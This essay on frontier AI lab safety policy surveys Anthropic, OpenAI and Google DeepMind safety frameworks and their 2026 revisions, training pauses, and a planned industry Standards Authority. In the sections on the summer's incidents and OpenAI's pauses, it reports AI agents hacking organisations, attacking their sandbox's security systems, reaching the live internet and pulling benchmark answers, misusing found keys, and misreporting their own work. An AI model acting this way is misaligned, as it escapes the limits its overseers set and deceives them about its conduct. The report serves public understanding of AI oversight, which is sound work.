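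What must Anthropic now do? It plans to log all its critical AI development and search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models, to run ambitious security projects, and to test its models' motives more systematically. It must also have an outsider review any risk report that it redacts heavily. It doesn't have to stop. (It did delay its next training run that month, but by choice, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.)

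Anthropic also recommends that labs at this stage restrict what insiders can do with a model, "up to and including the company's CEO". These controls would help guard against the secret request from a chief executive discussed earlier, but they are among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone.

Anthropic publishes dated goals and reports whether it has met them. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished the system in October, almost three months early. Public goals can evidently lead a company to do the work, at least when meeting them doesn't require it to hold back a product.

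### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, set two firm limits. The company would release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and would develop a model further only if that risk was "high" or lower.

The April 2025 version added an exception that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

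These conditions are better than nothing, because a public announcement would expose the decision to criticism. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and being safer than a reckless rival is a low standard. If a competitor released a model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more careful than that competitor.

In February 2026, a dispute arose over what OpenAI's existing safety rules required. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model OpenAI rated as having high cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that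 could also act on their own over long periods.

OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Its reading is hard to accept because, under that reading, the safeguards would depend on a test the company can't yet run. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. No independent body could settle the question before the model shipped.

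### What happened to the 20% pledge?

OpenAI also pledged in July 2023, when it announced Jan Leike's team, to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over four years. Anyone with access to the company's records could calculate whether it kept the pledge.

The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured at the time, so if that total grew tenfold, the company could keep its promise with 2% of the new total. Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received its promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. By then OpenAI had closed the team, less than a year into the four-year commitment.

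OpenAI could argue that the four years don't end until July 2027 and that other teams' safety research should count. But it set no schedule for providing the computing and hasn't published how much it provided. The team had no way to hold the company to its promise except by resigning and complaining in public, as Leike did.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, was more cautious than Anthropic's. If a model approached a dangerous level before safeguards were ready, Google would pause its release or development, or take other steps to keep it from reaching that level unprotected. The April 2026 version contains the allowance for poorly protected rival models described earlier.

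Google's record also includes a dispute over testing. It has promised new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on an abstract reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied to the update, and later that Google had run more tests and found the model safe to launch.

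A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think was already running on the new model. If so, the public had used it for seven days before Google published its evaluations. Google hasn't confirmed this, but a score that nearly triples looks like a material increase in performance, whichever model produced it.

All three companies' safety policies now include exceptions that depend on what competitors do. Such an exception is defensible when only one company has it, but because all three do, a single careless competitor could give them all a reason to lower their standards.

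### Who can approve a revision?

| Company | Who approves changes to the framework | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board must consult |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | An internal safety group, which makes a recommendation, and the board, which can reverse the decision |
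| Google DeepMind | Not stated publicly | Not stated publicly |

Anthropic's process is the strictest of the three, but insiders start it. The responsible scaling officer is Sam McCandlish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He and Amodei are both Anthropic founders.

The trust could in principle replace directors who approved a bad revision. However, its appointees seem to have become a majority only in April 2026, seven weeks after the board dropped the promise to pause. Later that month, the policy gave the trustees regular briefings and a say over outside reviews.

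The trustees have one stronger power, which comes close to a veto. If Anthropic thinks the industry's models are dangerous and its case for going ahead rests largely on rivals being just as risky, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This power is limited because the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide how to argue the case, so they could rest it on other grounds. The board could also delete this requirement after only consulting the trust.

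### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies in each area and chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

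| Company | Overall, and change since December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (same) | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (down from C+) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (same) | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (up from D) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (down from D) | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (same) | D- | D- | F |
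| xAI | F (down from D) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (down from D) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (new) | F | F | F |

The index found that the top four companies had weakened or voided their pause pledges, which matters more here than their grades. Russell said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", which goes further than the policies, since they still require safeguards in many cases. The experts gave Anthropic's framework the best grade even though the institute urged the company to reverse the February rewrite. A framework can therefore earn a high grade for being detailed and relatively open without binding the company.

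The institute isn't neutral about regulation. Its president, Max Tegmark, complained in a Los Angeles Times article carried by Magzter that AI companies are "completely unregulated". One of the seven graders, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. People who want stricter laws have a reason to grade voluntary measures harshly. But Anthropic doesn't dispute that it changed its pause pledge. It argues that the old promise would have achieved little while rivals carried on.

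### Broken, rewritten or corrected?

Critics often describe all these episodes as broken promises, but the differences affect what anyone could do about them.

xAI provides the clearest example of breaking a rule. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it can write and run code. Anthropic's late tests in 2024 also broke a rule, but by three days and with an admission.

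Some changes to safety policies are justified. Anthropic found that testing every three months led to rushed evaluations, so it extended the interval to six months and asked for more thorough ones. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards when a model reached an early threshold for copying itself, because it no longer thought the ability was dangerous enough at that level. A company that could never make such corrections would waste effort on the wrong dangers and might refuse to set any thresholds at all.

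A company can describe almost any retreat from a safety commitment as a correction. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the new rule protects people from the same danger by other means, and whether the company made the change just before the old rule would have become burdensome. The six-month interval does fairly well on both tests. Anthropic's decision to exclude sophisticated insiders from its security standard does worse. The company argued that biological attacks were more likely to come from many users tricking a model than from the few employees able to steal one. That may be right, but Anthropic reached this conclusion in the month it had to meet the standard, and it offered no substitute protection against those employees.

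Anthropic replaced its duty to pause with duties to report before the pause rule applied. It did so while it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached a threshold. It was open about the change and published its reasons, unlike xAI, which quietly dropped its public benefit status. But because Anthropic changed the rule first, it never committed a violation that anyone could punish. Gallagher points out that a law requiring companies to follow their published policies has the same gap, since it leaves them free to publish weaker ones.

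## When have labs held back models at a cost to themselves?

Labs have sometimes held back models when no written policy required it. In the summer of 2022, more than a year before it published a safety framework, Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude. Dario Amodei worried that releasing it would start a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems, so he kept it in internal testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, and the race began anyway. Amodei told the magazine he suspected he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

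Anthropic was then a little-known startup of about 50 people, so caution is the most likely motive. Motives are harder to judge in the 2026 cases, because by then the labs were also answering for security incidents and preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026. In April it announced the model, said it was too dangerous for the public and gave only a limited group access. According to The Decoder, ordinary customers first got a model of the same class in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes him but is otherwise deeply sceptical of Anthropic's motives.

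No known rule required Anthropic to hold Mythos back, and the company dropped its promise to pause in the same month that it started doing so. Outsiders could see that they couldn't buy the model, but they had to rely on Anthropic's word for how far ahead it was. They also couldn't rule out more ordinary reasons for a small release, such as a shortage of chips to run the model for millions of customers. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

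### The summer's break-ins and OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Other labs soon disclosed similar incidents, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organisations. On August 5, Meta admitted that its Muse model had hacked another company after a mistake during outside testing gave the model internet access. Google reported on September 18 that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

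On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, but gave no figure. It restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra was available by September 11.

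The extra work seems to have made Astra somewhat safer. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the exercise that led to the Hugging Face break-in, in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. Without production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI ran this test itself, and the company attributes some of Astra's better behaviour to long-running projects.

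### OpenAI's second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's second pause followed the September 20 incident in which a model in training reached an outside chatbot. The model had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so it wrote code to query real search engines, but the queries failed. It inferred that the task came from a public benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's data from the stored copy and searched it for an answer.

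OpenAI's safety case had assumed the model could not access the live internet. The company stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. Work on the others restarted on October 1, so the wider pause lasted at most 11 days.

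*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted development hours after disclosing other incidents from the summer. In one, agents found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, all of which turned out to be public.

On September 28 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks but less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes continued without permission or turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base, so it gave up a launch but kept much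 of the underlying work.

### Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's November pledges

Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cybersecurity experts, similar to how Anthropic handled Mythos. Outsiders could see that Google had limited access, but they couldn't check how dangerous the model was or how many sales Google lost by waiting.

Anthropic's next restraint applied before a model existed. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment were still not good enough. Anthropic has already moved dozens of employees to security and alignment work and is moving over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Scripps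 News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be nearly half of it. Six weeks is probably an upper limit on the loss, since Anthropic can keep improving the models it has already pretrained.

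Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. If researchers get 10% more done with the new model than with the old one, which they can still use while they wait, they lose only 1.4 days' worth of work (14 × 0.1). If the new model doubled their output, they would lose 14 days' worth. The rule therefore makes Anthropic give up little work at first, but it would give up much more if AI began to speed up research sharply, which is the danger the rule is meant to address.

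In all of these cases, the company's own management seems to have made the decision.

| Case | Trigger | How long | Cost to the company | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | It judged the model too dangerous for the public | February to June | Part of a lead of several months | Limited access, but not the size of the lead |
| First training pause (OpenAI) | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; the largest run waited until August 28 | Delayed research and launch | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
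| Second training pause (OpenAI) | An agent reached the internet | At most 11 days | Delayed research | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Deception and overstepping in tests | OpenAI cancelled this version | An October launch | That it didn't launch, but not the test results |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Safety concerns | The initial release | Probably some early sales | Limited access, but not the risk |
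| Pretraining delay (Anthropic) | No specific incident | At least six weeks | Up to six weeks of progress | That Anthropic also told investors about it |
| 14-day wait (Anthropic) | AI's growing role in AI research | 14 days per new frontier model | Small at first | Nothing yet |

The pretraining delay is easier to believe than it may seem from the table. Anthropic had disclosed in its October prospectus that it decided to wait "for more than a month", and even Tech Trenches accepts that the company rescheduled something. But nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Amodei's essay doesn't commit the company to letting anyone check the 14-day wait. An embedded evaluator could check it by looking at which research jobs used a new model in its first two weeks.

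### What have Amodei and Altman promised, and what do they ask of others?

Amodei's first essay on pacing, published on September 12, gave two reasons to slow down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

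Amodei proposed three steps but committed Anthropic to only one, letting in embedded evaluators. The others need rival labs and governments to act. In his second essay, on November 30, he added the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait, and asked for a law limiting every frontier lab. He described Anthropic's own measures as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time", so Anthropic can still end them when it chooses.

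At a staff meeting, Sam Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). He then endorsed Amodei's September proposal. On the day of the second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can outstrip people, and proof of adequate safeguards before any lab passes each new level of capability.

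OpenAI decided to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though rivals could learn from the numbers. It also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of the future, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. But OpenAI set no numerical limit and named nobody to enforce one. Amodei's promise to stop if he ever concludes that AI can't be built safely has a similar gap. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out.

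OpenAI reasonably complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that September's pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. In August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

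### Why did the labs hold back?

Commercial reasons alone could explain the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz notes that few customers want an agent that misreports its own work, and that Altman described the decision as "normal course" on CNBC. Poor product quality can't explain the training pauses, though, because they also delayed models that OpenAI still wanted to sell.

Public pressure is a more plausible explanation for the pauses. After the summer's break-ins, members of Congress worked on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump. In August the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its own post it lists the break-in first among the reasons for them.

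Even so, OpenAI's staff may have been as alarmed as the public. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios that researchers had found the problem "more long-term and widespread" than they first thought. His account is second-hand, so dated internal messages would be better evidence, especially if they showed researchers asking for September's wider pause before OpenAI had to tell anyone about the incidents involving government websites.

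A shortage of computing power could also have reduced what that pause cost OpenAI. By September 11, the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was straining its capacity. If the chips it took off training went to paying customers, it recovered some of the loss. But Brockman has said that OpenAI also paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face incident, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, and spare chips wouldn't have made up for that loss.

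Tech Trenches suggests that Anthropic's warnings help it raise money, noting that each one this year came close to a product launch or a financing event. But a lab that launches products every few weeks will have a launch near almost any date. Anthropic also described the pretraining delay to investors as a risk before it sold them $81 billion of shares, and promoted it as a safety measure only afterwards, which counts against the fundraising explanation.

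Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, so index funds had to buy the stock. It would be much better evidence of caution if Anthropic kept to a delay while its share price fell.

Amodei might also hope for a law that burdens his rivals. His proposal would cover only labs at or near the frontier, and Anthropic could afford the testing more easily than a challenger could. But delaying its own model helps those rivals, at least in the short run. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that leaked in October, was also weaker than what he now proposes. A company trying to burden its competitors would presumably have lobbied for a strict bill. The leak does suggest, though, that Anthropic may ask for less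 in private than it does in public.

The strongest evidence of caution comes from decisions labs made before anyone was pressing them. Anthropic held back both the first Claude and Mythos before the summer's break-ins, although each was a working product and the company believed it was giving up a lead. These cases show that a lab's leaders can choose restraint even when they expect to lose a lead, but not that different leaders would probably do the same.

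### Did any rule force these decisions?

OpenAI's August pause comes closest to a lab holding back a model at a cost to itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development once a model reaches the Critical level, so OpenAI can keep training if its leaders judge the safeguards good enough. Fortune (2026) reported a stricter commitment, to pause development once a model reached that level.

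The framework may still have made a difference. OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical while it was still unsure, even though this meant more work before release. Karnofsky had worried that strict rules would instead push labs to declare their models harmless. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

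But OpenAI's management kept control of the rule. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes management rewriting the framework while applying it. OpenAI's posts of August 18 and September 1 don't mention the Foundation's safety committee, though the committee could have halted Astra's release. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and says that the Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond those duties. OpenAI might therefore be able to violate the parts that go further without breaking any law.

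None of the other decisions appears to have been based on a rule that management couldn't waive. For example, securities law can punish Anthropic for lying to investors about its pretraining delay, but it doesn't stop the company from ending the delay early.

OpenAI had a chance to accept a restraint that it couldn't lift alone. In September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards, and invited Altman to join the request. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". OpenAI had good reasons to refuse, because the request was sweeping and its legal merits were doubtful. But the request would also have stopped OpenAI and none of its rivals, and neither Altman nor Amodei has offered to accept a binding limit that applies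 only to his own company.

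## Can the labs enforce rules on one another?

A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so even a careful chief executive may hurry. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The labs could try to remove that pressure by agreeing on common rules and punishing any lab that breaks them.

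### Why two labs that prefer caution might still race

Suppose two labs are each about to finish a new model. Each can spend three months on extra safety work or release it immediately. The table shows what each lab would earn, in billions of dollars, minus the damage it expects to suffer from accidents.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 12 |
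| Lab A hurries | A earns 12, B earns 3 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

Both labs would rather be careful together and earn $10 billion each than hurry together and earn $5 billion each. But Lab A earns $2 billion more by hurrying, whether Lab B is careful (12 instead of 10) or hurries (5 instead of 3). Lab B faces the same payoffs, so both hurry. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the labs agree on a $4 billion penalty for skipping the safety work. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the expected penalty is $1 billion, which is less than the $2 billion gain from hurrying, so both labs still hurry. If inspectors catch three violations in four, the expected penalty is $3 billion. Hurrying then earns a lab $9 billion instead of $12 billion when its rival is careful, and $2 billion instead of $5 billion when its rival hurries. Caution pays better in both cases, so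 both labs do the safety work.

A third lab that never joins the agreement can undo this. Lab C always hurries, and it takes the customers who won't wait. Suppose each member's gain from hurrying then rises from $2 billion to $4 billion. The expected penalty of $3 billion is now too low to deter them. The members could raise it, but then one of them might quit. Even if both stayed careful, Lab C could still cause the accident they were trying to prevent.

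The model is too pessimistic in one way, because real labs release many AI models and can retaliate. If the other lab would respond to haste by rushing from then on, a lab that rushes gains $2 billion once and loses $5 billion in every later round. Caution is then more profitable if each round has at least a 29% chance of being followed by another. But a lab can only retaliate against haste it can see, and a lab that expects its next AI model to settle the race for good has little reason to care about later rounds.

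The figures also depend on a hasty lab suffering little of the harm it might cause. A chief executive who fears a catastrophe might value hurrying ahead of a careful rival at only $8 billion. He would then choose caution if he could be sure that his rival would too, so he would need a way to check what the rival was doing more than a way to punish it. OpenAI's complaint that it can't tell whether other labs follow comparable standards fits this case. Investors who worry less about catastrophe may still value the outcomes as in the original table.

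### The plan for a Standards Authority

The labs already have an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes research on safety practices and helps its members share information about threats, but it isn't known to have penalised anyone. In July 2026 xAI was the only major frontier lab that wasn't a member, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

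That month, Hassabis proposed a stronger body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by brokerage firms and polices them under government supervision. It would set benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier models. At first, labs would voluntarily submit those models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

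Hassabis wanted the watchdog to have a majority of independent members on its board and hoped to have it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, and Musk called it a good starting point. Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models.

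*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that the White House was soon reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Mark Zuckerberg argued in public that delaying a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. He also discussed the proposal with President Trump by phone in August. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* relays two accounts of the call from Politico, one in which Zuckerberg opposed the proposal and another in which he asked only that the proposed body's appointees share the president's light-touch approach. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suggested a voluntary scheme like Hollywood's film ratings instead.

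A draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They provisionally called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

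The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also spell out what the labs' existing voluntary commitments require. That could be useful on its own, because many of those commitments are worded so vaguely that they are hard to check. The organisers had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some organisers doubted it had the resources to keep up.

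The organisers' list of possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. For scientific adviser they considered Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, whom 李 describes as a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. They had not yet approached everyone on the list.

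Some of these people have ties that could make enforcement awkward. METR needs the labs' cooperation to do its work, and Christiano would advise a body that judges OpenAI while helping to govern OpenAI's parent foundation. He was also one of Anthropic's first trustees. Few people understand frontier models well and have no such ties, so the Authority would probably need strict rules on who may take part in which decisions.

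Meta is the most obvious candidate for Lab C. The organisers did not expect to assess Meta in the first round, though a sufficiently capable Meta model could come under the standards later. Zuckerberg thinks the biggest risk from AI is that one entity gains too much control, and a body that decided which models may be released would have a lot of control. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he has offered instead to have Meta's independent board approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. But Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors, so the board's approval and review would not reassure a competitor deciding whether to slow down.

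On December 3, Meta and the other signers of the White House's September accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The Authority appears not to have launched by then, so the companies will probably choose their auditors before it can certify any.

### What could the Authority do to a member that refuses?

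Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the founders have not set out any enforcement powers for the Authority. It is therefore unclear what would happen if the Authority found that a member's new model could break into power grids and told the company to wait 60 days, but the company released the model anyway.

The Authority could publish its findings, which might scare off some customers and would give governments a reason to act. It could also withdraw the company's certification or expel the company. But expulsion would free the company from the rules it had just broken. If the three founders shared the costs equally, expelling one would also cut the Authority's income by a third.

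Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that international standards bodies for banking and money laundering worked because countries and banks faced real consequences for non-compliance. TechCentral quotes him as saying that without such consequences, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

The members could sign a contract under which each deposits, say, $4 billion with a bank and forfeits it if an arbitrator finds that it broke the rules or quit to avoid them. Courts can enforce contracts like this, and the deposit would avoid the need to collect money from an unwilling member. No lab has offered to do this. Nguyen and colleagues propose a milder version in which labs jointly commit money and access to their models, including unreleased ones, for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw the money or the access.

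Outsiders could also make leaving more expensive. If insurers charged uncertified labs more, or large customers refused to buy from them, a company would have more reason to comply with a 60-day delay. This might even persuade Meta to join. Because Google and Microsoft sell computing power to their competitors, the labs could get the same effect faster by cutting off an expelled member. But an agreement among competitors to boycott another company is among the things antitrust law most clearly discourages.

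### Lessons from chemicals, nuclear power and finance

| Body | What it can do to a firm that refuses | Can a firm stay outside? | Government power behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, in the 1990s | Little, short of expulsion from the trade association | Yes | None for its own codes |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Give a poor grade, which can raise the firm's insurance costs | Not in practice | A regulator that can shut plants |
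| FINRA | Fine, suspend or expel it | Not if it sells securities to the public | A regulator that supervises FINRA itself |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Not yet announced | Yes | None planned |

American chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of their trade association had to adopt codes on pollution and safety, but the programme had no explicit penalties and did not require outside audits. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' pollution records with those of other chemical firms and found that members improved no faster. A firm could join and benefit from the programme's reputation while changing very little. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

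Frontier labs might do better because there are so few of them. They hire each other's staff and study each other's products, so they can spot a laggard more easily than a large trade association can. But King and Lenox could do their study only because US law makes factories report their toxic emissions, and no comparable measure exists for the danger of an AI model. If the Authority failed as Responsible Care did, researchers might be unable to show it.

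Nuclear power is the most encouraging case. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, some borrowed from other utilities, grade each plant, and the industry's chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

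In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, then sharply criticised the owner's senior management, and the company's two top executives soon left. The executives' peers respected INPO's assessment, but the regulator's shutdown had already cut off the plant's income. Emergency shutdowns across the industry fell sharply in INPO's first two decades, but the commission was also tightening its rules, so the improvement can't all be INPO's work.

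Utilities in those years mostly served separate territories, so a company that closed a reactor didn't lose customers to another. They also believed that a second serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. AI labs face some of the same danger, and the break-in at Hugging Face led to demands to regulate all of them. But they compete for the same customers, so each can profit from another's delay, and they have no mutual insurer or equivalent of the commission.

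FINRA has the strongest powers. It can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. A broker can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, and then to the courts. Firms that sell securities to the public generally must belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a business. FINRA loses little by expelling one firm, because more than 3,000 fund it.

The planned Authority would be funded like FINRA but would lack FINRA's compulsory membership and its supervisor. Its work would also differ. The Next Web, citing Politico, notes that FINRA has little to do with approving new investment products, whereas an AI standards body would mainly examine new models before release.

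Nguyen and colleagues raise two further problems. A test of a model's hacking ability might produce a finding that is itself a national security secret, which FINRA's examiners have never done, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. They also compare labs that pay for their own evaluation to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA gives public representatives a majority on its board to limit such conflicts, but those representatives can develop conflicts of their own.

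### What may competitors agree on?

The labs might break antitrust law if they bind one another tightly. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

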